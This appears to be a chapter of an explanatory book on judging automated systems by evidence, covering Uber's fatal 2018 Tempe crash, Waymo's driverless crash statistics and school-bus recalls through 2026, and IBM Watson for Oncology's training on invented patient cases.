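Uber's software raised many false alarms. Several employees told Business Insider that the shadows of tree branches could stop the car. An Uber spokesperson denied this, saying that the car stopped only for actual branches. Employees also said that the software had trouble predicting where pedestrians would go.

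A hypothetical example shows why switching off hard braking is tempting. Suppose a car brakes hard for no reason once every 5 miles and meets a real emergency once every 10,000 miles. On a 10-mile ride, a passenger can expect two needless jolts. With hard braking switched off there are none, and the chance that the ride includes a real emergency is about one in a thousand. The demonstration will almost certainly go better, but the software still makes the same mistakes and the passenger can no longer feel them. Over a million miles, the same car will meet about 100 real emergencies without being able to brake hard.

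Still, the engineers' worry about sudden stops was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed a needless stop, but hard braking for shadows could explain some of them.

By March 2018, Uber's software waited one second before acting when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g (about 7 metres per second squared) or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. Uber called this "action suppression". The pause gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. If the hazard remained and braking up to the limit would prevent a collision, the car did so. If a collision had become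 unavoidable, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for choosing between conflicting commands. That left the operator as the only protection in an emergency. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, who had to watch the road and log unusual events on a tablet. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it put more test cars on the road.

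### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. The NTSB reconstructed how the software labelled her from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
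| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object in turn | next lane and standing still in turn |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; emergency recognised, one-second suppression begins |
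| 0.2 | bicycle | suppression ends; alert sounds and gentle slowing begins |

Uber's software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk. Each time her label changed, the software also discarded the record of her past positions, which it needed to work out that she was moving. So although it tracked her all the way across the road, it kept treating her as standing still or travelling parallel to the car.

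The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and braked after the impact.

Rough estimates suggest that removing the one-second pause before braking, and changing nothing else, would have helped only modestly. The speeds in the NTSB's table put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at the full 0.71 g from that moment would have cut the impact speed to 17 or 18 miles an hour. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 miles an hour. Under the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20. The software's failure for over four seconds to recognise that somebody was walking across the road mattered far more.

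The Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

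### The person left in charge

The operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's interface, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings (Connecticut Public, 2018). But in its final report, the NTSB found that her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip and that she had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time, and concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone.

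The National Transportation Safety Board listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The self-driving unit had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations filled that role without safety experience. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it had good reason to expect others were doing the same.

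The NTSB also described "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Research going back decades finds that the more rarely a machine fails, the worse people are at noticing when it does. This operator had completed the same loop 73 times. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green finds it inexplicable that the NTSB could describe an inevitable loss of vigilance and then name the operator as the probable cause. His objection has some force, since the NTSB concludes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. She did choose to stream a show, which is worse than letting her mind wander. But Uber relied on one bored person's attention alone to protect anyone crossing the road from a known weakness in its software. Using a human supervisor is a sensible part of testing in stages only if the company checks that the supervisor is paying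 attention.

### Did "Dara's ride" switch off the brakes?

The documents show that the target for bad experiences came first and the email suppressing emergency manoeuvres followed two days later, while Uber was planning the chief executive's ride. Autofile, which carried the *New York Times* report soon after the crash, independently reports that local managers wanted to give him a glitch-free ride.

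Some employees believe the engineers suppressed braking because of the ride. Business Insider's main investigation says only that the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part" by a wish to please the boss. A short companion article, Matousek and Bort's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, omits the "may have been". The main investigation is closer to the evidence, because it also quotes insiders who blamed something less deliberate. One engineer described teams that did not know another team had disabled a feature or that a feature had failed on the test track.

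Everything Uber's engineers are known to have written about the change, including the email, gives a safety reason, and Uber later told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms. The NTSB's report does not mention the planned ride. The engineers had probably been considering the change before the document arrived, because two days is very little time to think it up and agree on it. But the unit had been measuring smoothness for most of a year and was already under pressure to improve it before that November. Both motives could easily have led to the same change. Even if nobody was thinking of the chief executive when writing the email, a smoothness target rewarded the suppression, and a smooth ride would have given him no hint of what the software was getting wrong.

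### Counting miles and takeovers

Uber also judged its progress by how many miles its cars drove and how far they went between interventions, when a human takes over. In early March 2017 the cars averaged 0.8 miles per intervention over 20,354 miles, according to Highways Magazine (2017). A year later Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo was reporting about 5,600 in California. A gap that wide almost certainly reflected some real difference, but total miles and miles per intervention were both poor measures of whether Uber's cars were becoming safer.

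Test fleets accumulate miles fastest on familiar roads, and Uber's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times. Operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training prepared them for it, but the software still had no provision for such pedestrians. Another thousand laps would have raised the mileage without fixing this. Uber also raised its mileage by moving to one operator per car, which left one fewer person watching the road.

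The number of interventions depends on the operator as much as on the car. If one operator takes over whenever a situation looks doubtful, once every 10 miles, and another waits to see what happens and takes over once every 20, the second car appears twice as good even if the software is identical. A company can also improve the figure by letting its software continue in situations where it used to hand control back to the operator, a danger that the NTSB raises about California's requirement to report such events each year.

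Uber's cars could not brake hard at the first sign of danger, so safety depended on operators taking over early and often, but by this measure every takeover made the unit's progress look worse. In its November 2018 safety report, Uber accepted that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". According to Business Insider, when managers focus on miles driven without help, employees may feel that they should not take control even when they ought to. Former employees also blamed bonuses paid for hitting milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received these bonuses and that it had since abolished them.

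### After the crash

Khosrowshahi's April visit was cancelled. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that Uber said the cancellation had nothing to do with the crash, but Business Insider attributes it to the crash.

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. It put two people in each car again and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked hard even if it could only soften a collision. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which suggests that the conflict between the two systems could have been solved before the crash.

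Uber reran the Tempe crash in simulation with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and missed Herzberg. That is encouraging, but the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent. Uber also reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed the one-second pause. It had tested the change only at low speed, so the result is weak evidence of how the cars would behave on a road like the one in Tempe, where the limit was 45 mph.

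The pressure to stage a public demonstration continued after the crash. In September 2018, while the cars were still off the road, the unit's senior leaders heard at a meeting that "we need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", according to documents that Business Insider saw.

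## Waymo: from demonstration rides to 271 million driverless miles

When Uber's managers called for a public demonstration in 2018, engineers had been staging impressive drives in self-driving cars for more than twenty years. Waymo also began with demonstrations, as a Google project that set out to complete a list of routes and later carried a blind man as a passenger. It went on to run a driverless taxi service, which by mid-2026 had covered enough miles for a serious comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers.

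### Two American road shows

On 23 July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University left Pittsburgh for San Diego in a computer-steered Pontiac minivan, a trip they promoted as "No Hands Across America". A member of the team, writing in The Robot Report, puts the autonomous share at 98.2%, or 2,797 of 2,849 miles. That figure covers only steering, because the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, as Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* notes.

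The steering program, RALPH, found the middle of the lane in a video picture by looking for lane markings, road edges, ruts and even the car ahead. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), the two men had to take the wheel on freshly paved roads without markings, when the sun was low, and in some shadows. So the 52 miles they steered, about 2% of the journey, came where the road didn't look as RALPH expected. Nobody could be sure when that would happen next, so a person had to stay ready for all 2,849 miles.

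The drive was still closer to a test than most demonstrations are. The team had developed RALPH only a few months earlier, suspected it would fail on unfamiliar roads, and crossed the country partly to collect examples. They also counted the miles on which it failed.

A bigger demonstration followed in San Diego. In a 1991 law, Congress had asked for a fully automated road or test track by 1997, though it did not fund the research until 1995. The resulting demonstration ran for four days in August 1997 on 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 and opened before more than 500 guests, according to The Auto Channel's *NAHSC* (1997). In one part, eight Buicks drove in a column 6.5 metres apart, following magnets in the road. Jim Rillings, one of the organisers, told The Independent that the ride was exciting for about 15 seconds and then "really dull", which he meant as praise.

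Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau (1997), in *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration*, openly describe how they arranged Carnegie Mellon's part. Their car changed lanes to let a faster minivan pass, swerved around an orange plastic barrel, stopped when obstacles blocked its lane and obeyed speed commands from a fictitious traffic centre. The team simulated traffic in the next lane so that the car would stop instead of swerving again. They designed the scenario to make the scripted lane changes easy, and a safety driver could overpower the steering motor at any time. These arrangements were acceptable in a demonstration of what might be possible, but the cars met only situations that the engineers had planned.

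The same paper describes automated trucks at a test track in Nevada that had logged more than 800,000 kilometres, far more than any vehicle in San Diego. They followed a buried cable around a 2.9-kilometre oval to wear out samples of asphalt. They drove so exactly the same line that, where the cable lay slightly crooked, they wore grooves into the road and the operators had to repave it. Thorpe and his co-authors thought the system did its job admirably but probably would not suit mass use. The distance was very good evidence of how the trucks drove on that oval, but much weaker evidence of how they would drive on other roads.

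### Ten routes and one blind passenger

In early 2009 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, challenged the engineers of their new self-driving project to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020) says the team finished the first by December and the last in mid-2010. Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010) reported that the cars had driven 140,000 miles by October 2010, so the ten successful runs made up less than 1% of the driving.

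Waymo does not give the number of attempts per route, which matters as much as the number of takes behind a demonstration film. A car that needs help at random, on average once every 50 miles, has only about a one-in-seven chance of completing a 100-mile route without help, but a better than 90% chance of doing so at least once in twenty tries. Ten years later, Waymo said that demonstration videos are fun to make and that the real challenge is to scale up to millions of safe rides.

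Steve Mahan, the retired director of a centre for blind people in California, is legally blind. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) describes how he rode in Google's cars with less and less human support. In 2012 he sat in the driver's seat of a Prius with a trained test driver and a police escort. In 2014 he rode in a closed parking lot. On 20 October 2015, the date given by Waymo (2023), he rode alone through ordinary traffic in Austin, Texas, in a small prototype with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. The car handled four-way stops, left turns across traffic, a pedestrian with a stroller and a school bus.

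This ride deserves more credit than the 2016 Tesla film. Nobody in the car could have taken over the driving, and Google would have been reckless to send Mahan out without substantial earlier evidence. But the ride itself was only one success on one sunny morning. The test driver who had accompanied him in 2012 wrote that he was confident the car could handle even the most challenging situations. The fleet still drove another million miles with test drivers over the following months, and the public could not take a driverless ride for another five years.

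### The forecasts for 2020

Many people expected self-driving cars sooner. Piper (2020), in *self-driving cars turned out to be harder than people expected*, recalls a *Guardian* prediction that its readers would be permanent back-seat drivers by 2020, and a headline with a forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by then. General Motors, Toyota, Honda and Waymo had all announced cars for 2020. Musk had promised them for 2018 and then for 2020. According to a post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Chris Urmson, who once led Google's project, had hoped his son would not need a driving licence by 2020. Brooks also keeps a list of predictions that car executives have made since 2017, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that none had come true by 2024.

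Brooks has long argued that driverless cars would take longer than most people thought, so a list like his naturally tends to include predictions that failed. Some engineers judged the pace well. Pomerleau and his colleagues said in 1995 that full autonomy was 10 to 20 years away, which was too early but not absurdly so. In 2010 Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's project, said deployment was more than eight years away.

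On 8 October 2020, ten years after Thrun's estimate and in the year of the failed forecasts, Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of metropolitan Phoenix, Arizona. According to Waymo (2020), the company had carried selected passengers since 2017, and earlier in 2020 between 5% and 10% of its rides had nobody at the wheel. Only a group of people who had signed non-disclosure agreements could take those driverless rides. Limiting the rides at first was a sensible way to introduce a dangerous machine, but the agreements prevented outsiders from learning from the passengers how often a ride went wrong.

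### How many miles would prove it

Running a public service does not establish how safe the cars are. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel for mileage alone to show how safe they are.

Their starting point was the human record. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. Treat each mile as a try and a death as a failure, and the rule of three gives the distance that a fleet must cover without a single death before one can be 95% confident that its rate is no worse:

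3/n = 1.09/100,000,000

n ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra added that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks. That does little to help establish safety before launch, because the test itself would put 10,000 unproven cars on the road.

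The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths, and a car could fail that test despite being safer than human drivers. A car with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over that distance, so it would have only about a 9% chance of having none. A car ten times safer than human drivers would have about a 74% chance.

Real fleets will have some deaths, and then the statistician has to estimate a rate. Random counts vary by roughly the square root of their size, so a 95% interval around x deaths extends about 1.96 × √x on either side. As a share of the count itself, that is 1.96/√x. To know the rate to within 20%,

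1.96/√x = 0.2, so x ≈ 96

A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would take 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths. Showing that a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, takes about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

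| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The table explains why robotaxi companies publish injury rates and not death rates. Injuries are frequent enough to count within a few years.

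Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that these calculations are simplified. The calculations treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and police records miss many injuries. They also assume that the system and its pattern of use don't change, as Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, pointed out on a mailing list for safety engineers (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). He still agreed with the main conclusion that a company relying only on accident-free miles will wait a long time.

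Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release through test driving alone and would also need simulation, staged scenarios and pilot schemes. They expected some uncertainty to remain even then.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco area and 67 million in Los Angeles. The rest were in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its cars' crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same places.

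| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag went off in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

The rate of 0.01 is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of about 95%. That implies roughly 3 serious crashes, compared with roughly 58 expected for human drivers.

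Because three crashes is a small count, Waymo uses an exact Poisson interval to show how much chance could have affected it. The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare, independent events. The upper limit is the true rate at which a fleet would have three or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which it would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. For three crashes, the limits are about 0.6 and 8.8 expected crashes, or 0.002 and 0.032 per million miles. Even the upper limit is less than a sixth of the human benchmark. Nobody can tell from this record whether Waymo prevents 85% or 99% of serious crashes, but luck can't plausibly account for the whole difference between Waymo and human drivers.

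Waymo calculates uncertainty for the percentage reductions with a related method, the Clopper-Pearson interval. It pools robotaxi and human crashes and works out Waymo's share of the total. If robotaxis crashed as often per mile as human drivers, their share of the crashes would on average match their share of the miles.

The reduction in injury crashes varies by type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93. The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. This category includes cases where someone runs into the back of a Waymo. The software can only partly prevent these, though a car that stops unexpectedly can also contribute to them, as Uber found.

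### Making the two counts comparable

A comparison like this one can go wrong in the crashes, the miles or the benchmark, as Tesla's "10 times" claim did.

Robotaxi companies must report almost any contact to NHTSA, even a scratch, while crash figures for human drivers come from police reports, which leave out many small collisions. Waymo therefore compares only crashes in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed, regardless of fault. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was parked in a proper space, because police data do not count such vehicles either.

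People also fail to report some injury crashes, about 32% by NHTSA's estimate, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for "any injury" to compensate. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

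Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers must also be compared in the same units. When two cars collide, police record one crash and two crashed vehicles. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A robotaxi fleet counts its own crashed vehicles, so the correct human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are relative to human drivers.

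*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compares Waymo's published mileage with state estimates of how far people drive, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo also weights each part of a city by how much its cars drive there, to correct for the kind of distortion that the mix of roads caused in Tesla's figures. In a made-up example, people have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, so their average is 3.2. If the robotaxis do 70% of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 6.2.

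In this example the weighting raises the human crash rate, which makes the benchmark easier for Waymo to beat. Sceptics may want to check it, and Waymo publishes the data needed to redo the calculation, along with the identification number of every crash it counts. The benchmark still does not account for time of day. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but the state mileage figures are yearly averages that do not separate night from day.

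Kusano and colleagues worked for Waymo, and their study covered only the first 56.7 million miles, to January 2025. They found that Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and did not do significantly worse in any type of crash. The study passed peer review, which checks the method and reasoning but not the company's mileage records.

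### Objections from outside

In July 2026 Quartz, summarising the *Los Angeles Times*, listed the main criticisms of Waymo's figures. The cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, severe crashes are too few for precise conclusions, and most of the data come from Waymo or from studies with its partners. Critics wanted more independent evaluation.

The dependence on Waymo's own mileage figures is a real but limited weakness. If the company had overstated its miles, its true crash rate would be proportionally higher. To erase the difference in injury crashes, however, it would have to have driven less than a fifth of the miles it claims, and an error or deception of that size would be hard to hide because outsiders can count its cars on the streets.

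The figures for serious injuries are more fragile because they depend on police reports. Waymo requests these reports for crashes that it has reported to NHTSA as serious or fatal, and counts those in which the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. It would not request a report for a crash it first reported as moderate, even if the police had judged the injury worse. Some police reports also arrive too late for publication. Waymo's count is three, so a few missing cases would matter a lot. But even if the true number were nine, Waymo would have about 84% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

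Another objection, which Koopman had raised about robotaxis in general, is that a car on its way to the next customer has nobody inside who could be hurt. Waymo has a good reply, which is that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell about as much as injuries did. Critics also object that the human benchmark includes old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models, and 92% fewer than drivers in general. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap, although Waymo took part in that study too. There are no good public data for comparing Waymo with taxi drivers or sober drivers.

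The figures cover only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. They also come from cities without much snow. They support a claim about taxis on mapped streets in five warm metropolitan areas, but do not show how a Waymo behaves at 65 miles an hour or in Minneapolis in January.

The record also mixes many versions of the software. Waymo drove nearly 80% of its miles after January 2025, so the average mostly describes recent versions, but a bad update in one month could go unnoticed in that average.

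### Deaths, which the miles can't settle yet

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but this does not mean Waymo has almost proved that its cars are no more deadly than human drivers. The 275 million applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo's cars had hardly driven. Waymo states that it has too few miles for a statistically sound comparison of deaths and does not report them as a separate category.

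How soon Waymo can show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers depends on how much safer they are. If they were only 20% better, Waymo would need 11 billion miles, which would take about 70 years at its average pace between February 2025 and June 2026. If they prevent 80% of deaths, the fleet would have an 87% chance of having two deaths or fewer in about 580 million miles, which would be enough to show with 95% confidence that it beats the national human rate. At the same pace, Waymo would reach 580 million miles in about two years, and sooner if its fleet grows.

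In the meantime, Waymo points to a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The simulation has the same weakness as Uber's simulated rerun of the Tempe crash. It can only include kinds of crash that have already happened to people, so it leaves out mistakes that only a computer would make.

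### The school buses

On Mahan's 2015 ride through Austin, the car passed a school bus without trouble. Ten years later, Waymo's cars made a mistake when passing school buses in the same city.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars slowed down or stopped, but sometimes then drove on. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was still crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and in December Waymo announced a voluntary recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. The recall was a software update, which the company said had reached all the affected cars by mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School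 Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The violations continued, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced that it had opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the earlier remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo declared the remedy complete. Since January, the agency had also been investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

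Waymo could have an excellent crash rate despite a fault like this one, because passing a stopped school bus usually hurts nobody. If one illegal pass in a thousand hit a child, there would be a more than 97% chance that none of the 25 passes the two school districts recorded did so. Even a thousand passes would, on average, add one injury to the seven pedestrian injuries in Waymo's record, and the company could still report far fewer than human drivers.

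Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group encountered. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published such figures. But unlike a human driver's bad habit, which is that driver's alone, a mistake that one Waymo car makes beside a bus is likely to recur in the others because they share their software.

The cars stopped for school buses but then drove off too soon, so a video that ended a few seconds early would have been accurate but badly misleading. A proper test of the failed update would have had the cars encounter buses hundreds of times, in different lanes and light, with the bus lights flashing until the last child had crossed, and counted every early departure. Waymo may have run such a test, but if it did, the test evidently left out some condition present on Austin's streets.

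*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Waymo's response that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and had received no citations since March 2026. This is consistent with NHTSA's account if most of the later violations fell between November and March. The lack of citations doesn't show that the cars have stopped passing school buses, because a car is cited only if somebody notices the violation and pursues it, and schools are closed for much of the summer. To show that the problem is fixed, Waymo would have to publish how many stopped buses its cars have met since March and how many they passed.

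## IBM Watson for Oncology: from a quiz show to cancer treatment

Car crashes are easy to recognise, so anyone with honest records can compare Waymo's with those of human drivers. A cancer doctor's mistakes are much harder to count, because patients can die after the best available treatment or recover after a poor one. IBM faced this problem when it adapted Watson, a computer system that had won a television quiz, to advise doctors on cancer treatment.

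### What Watson won

In February 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the strongest players in the history of the American quiz show Jeopardy!, and won the $1 million first prize. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* puts the audience at 15 million. On Jeopardy!, the host reads a clue phrased as an answer, and the contestants supply the question. Watson received each clue as text, searched its stored documents for possible responses, scored the evidence for each one and pressed the buzzer only if the best one scored high enough.

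The quiz show was a demanding demonstration because IBM did not write the clues and could have lost in public. Watson also made mistakes. In a round on US cities it answered "Toronto", but it had bet less than $1,000 on that response and won anyway.

Choosing a cancer treatment is a different task from answering quiz clues. The writers of a quiz know the correct response before the show, and the host confirms it within seconds. Specialists often disagree about how to treat a cancer patient, especially after the first treatment has failed, and even years later nobody knows how that patient would have done on another drug. The patient's history is also much longer than a clue of a sentence or two, and is spread through years of notes full of abbreviations and errors. Doctors who are unsure must still make a decision, whereas a contestant can skip the clue, and a wrong treatment can be fatal.

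Watson's victory was good evidence that a computer could answer factual questions in ordinary English, but it provided hardly any evidence about medicine. IBM still went on staging impressive displays. A 2019 IEEE Spectrum article, quoted in Language Log's *Ouch*, describes an "immersion room" in Manhattan, rather like a small planetarium, where IBM showed Watson to prospective clients and journalists.

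### The $62 million adviser in Houston

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, signed a contract with IBM in June 2012 to build a Watson-based system called the Oncology Expert Advisor. Texas Medical Center (2014) described it as a "knowledge equalizer" that proposes treatments suited to each patient and alerts doctors to developing side effects. The description was in the present tense, like the caption on Tesla's 2016 film, but the system never got beyond pilots inside MD Anderson.

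Some doctors who saw it were impressed. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* cites a June 2015 *Washington Post* article in which Koichi Takahashi, a leukaemia specialist at MD Anderson, called Watson's ability to synthesise a patient's history "amazing" and added, "He beats me." His praise is useful because he knew the job, but summarising a history is only the first step towards choosing a treatment.

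The University of Texas published an audit of the project on 31 January 2017. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) gives the cost as $62.1 million. IBM received about $39 million, and the consultants PwC received most of the rest. According to the IT management magazine CIO, the university extended the IBM contract 12 times, and the project grew from one blood disease to five more types of leukaemia and then to lung cancer. By September 2016 no doctor was using the system in ordinary care. The agreement then in force called it "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and prohibited its use in treating patients.

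The auditors examined contracts and purchasing, and warned readers not to take their report as an opinion on the system's scientific basis or abilities, so the audit does not show that Watson gave bad medical advice. IBM pointed this out and claimed 90% accuracy in lung cancer. *Research and Application of Artificial Intelligence Based on Electronic Health Records*, a review of 148 studies, cites a recall of 0.999 and a precision of 0.88 for the same system in lung cancer. This means that the system found almost all the suitable treatments, but about one in eight of its suggestions was unsuitable.

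Lynda Chin, who had led the project until 2015, said in Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, "It is a success technically." Even if she was right, the system may have been useless to the hospital, because MD Anderson replaced its electronic records system in 2016 and nobody updated the adviser to work with the new one. This is a plain example of distribution shift, since any accuracy measured in the pilots applied to a kind of record that the hospital no longer kept.

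Chin later described a more basic problem. She said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients are not many for a computer to discover which small groups respond to which drugs, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply data on more.

### Training on invented patients

IBM had meanwhile developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In 2017 the health news site STAT investigated it in an article that Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. IBM had been selling it for three years by then, and hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

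The reporters watched a training session on bladder cancer with three cancer specialists and five IBM engineers. The doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend if the cancer persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Watson shows its top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange and options it advises against in red. The doctors struggled to assign the colours because there was so little evidence. Watson learned from the treatment preferences of the hospital's doctors, not from how long earlier patients had lived.

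Watson also searched the medical literature, but only for articles that supported a recommendation it had already derived from its training. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but supported the recommendation with a study of patients whose cancer had reached them.

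Watson's medical judgement came from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital. Some customers did not know this, including an American hospital chief who thought the database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer. Scientific American compares Watson to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because nobody in New York was choosing the treatment while a hospital in Korea consulted the system.

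STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (July 2018) reported that many of the training cases were "synthetic", meaning that doctors had made up the patients. One or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM chose these numbers without a statistician's advice.

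Memorial Sloan Kettering gave a sensible reason for inventing patients. Treatment changes quickly, and old records show how doctors treated people years ago. Teachers of medicine use made-up cases too. The weakness is that a small set of invented cases leaves out many kinds of patient. If five features of a patient affect the choice of drug and each can take three values, there are 3^5, or 243, combinations, so 106 cases cannot include them all. Real patients also have combinations of illnesses that a doctor inventing a case might not think of.

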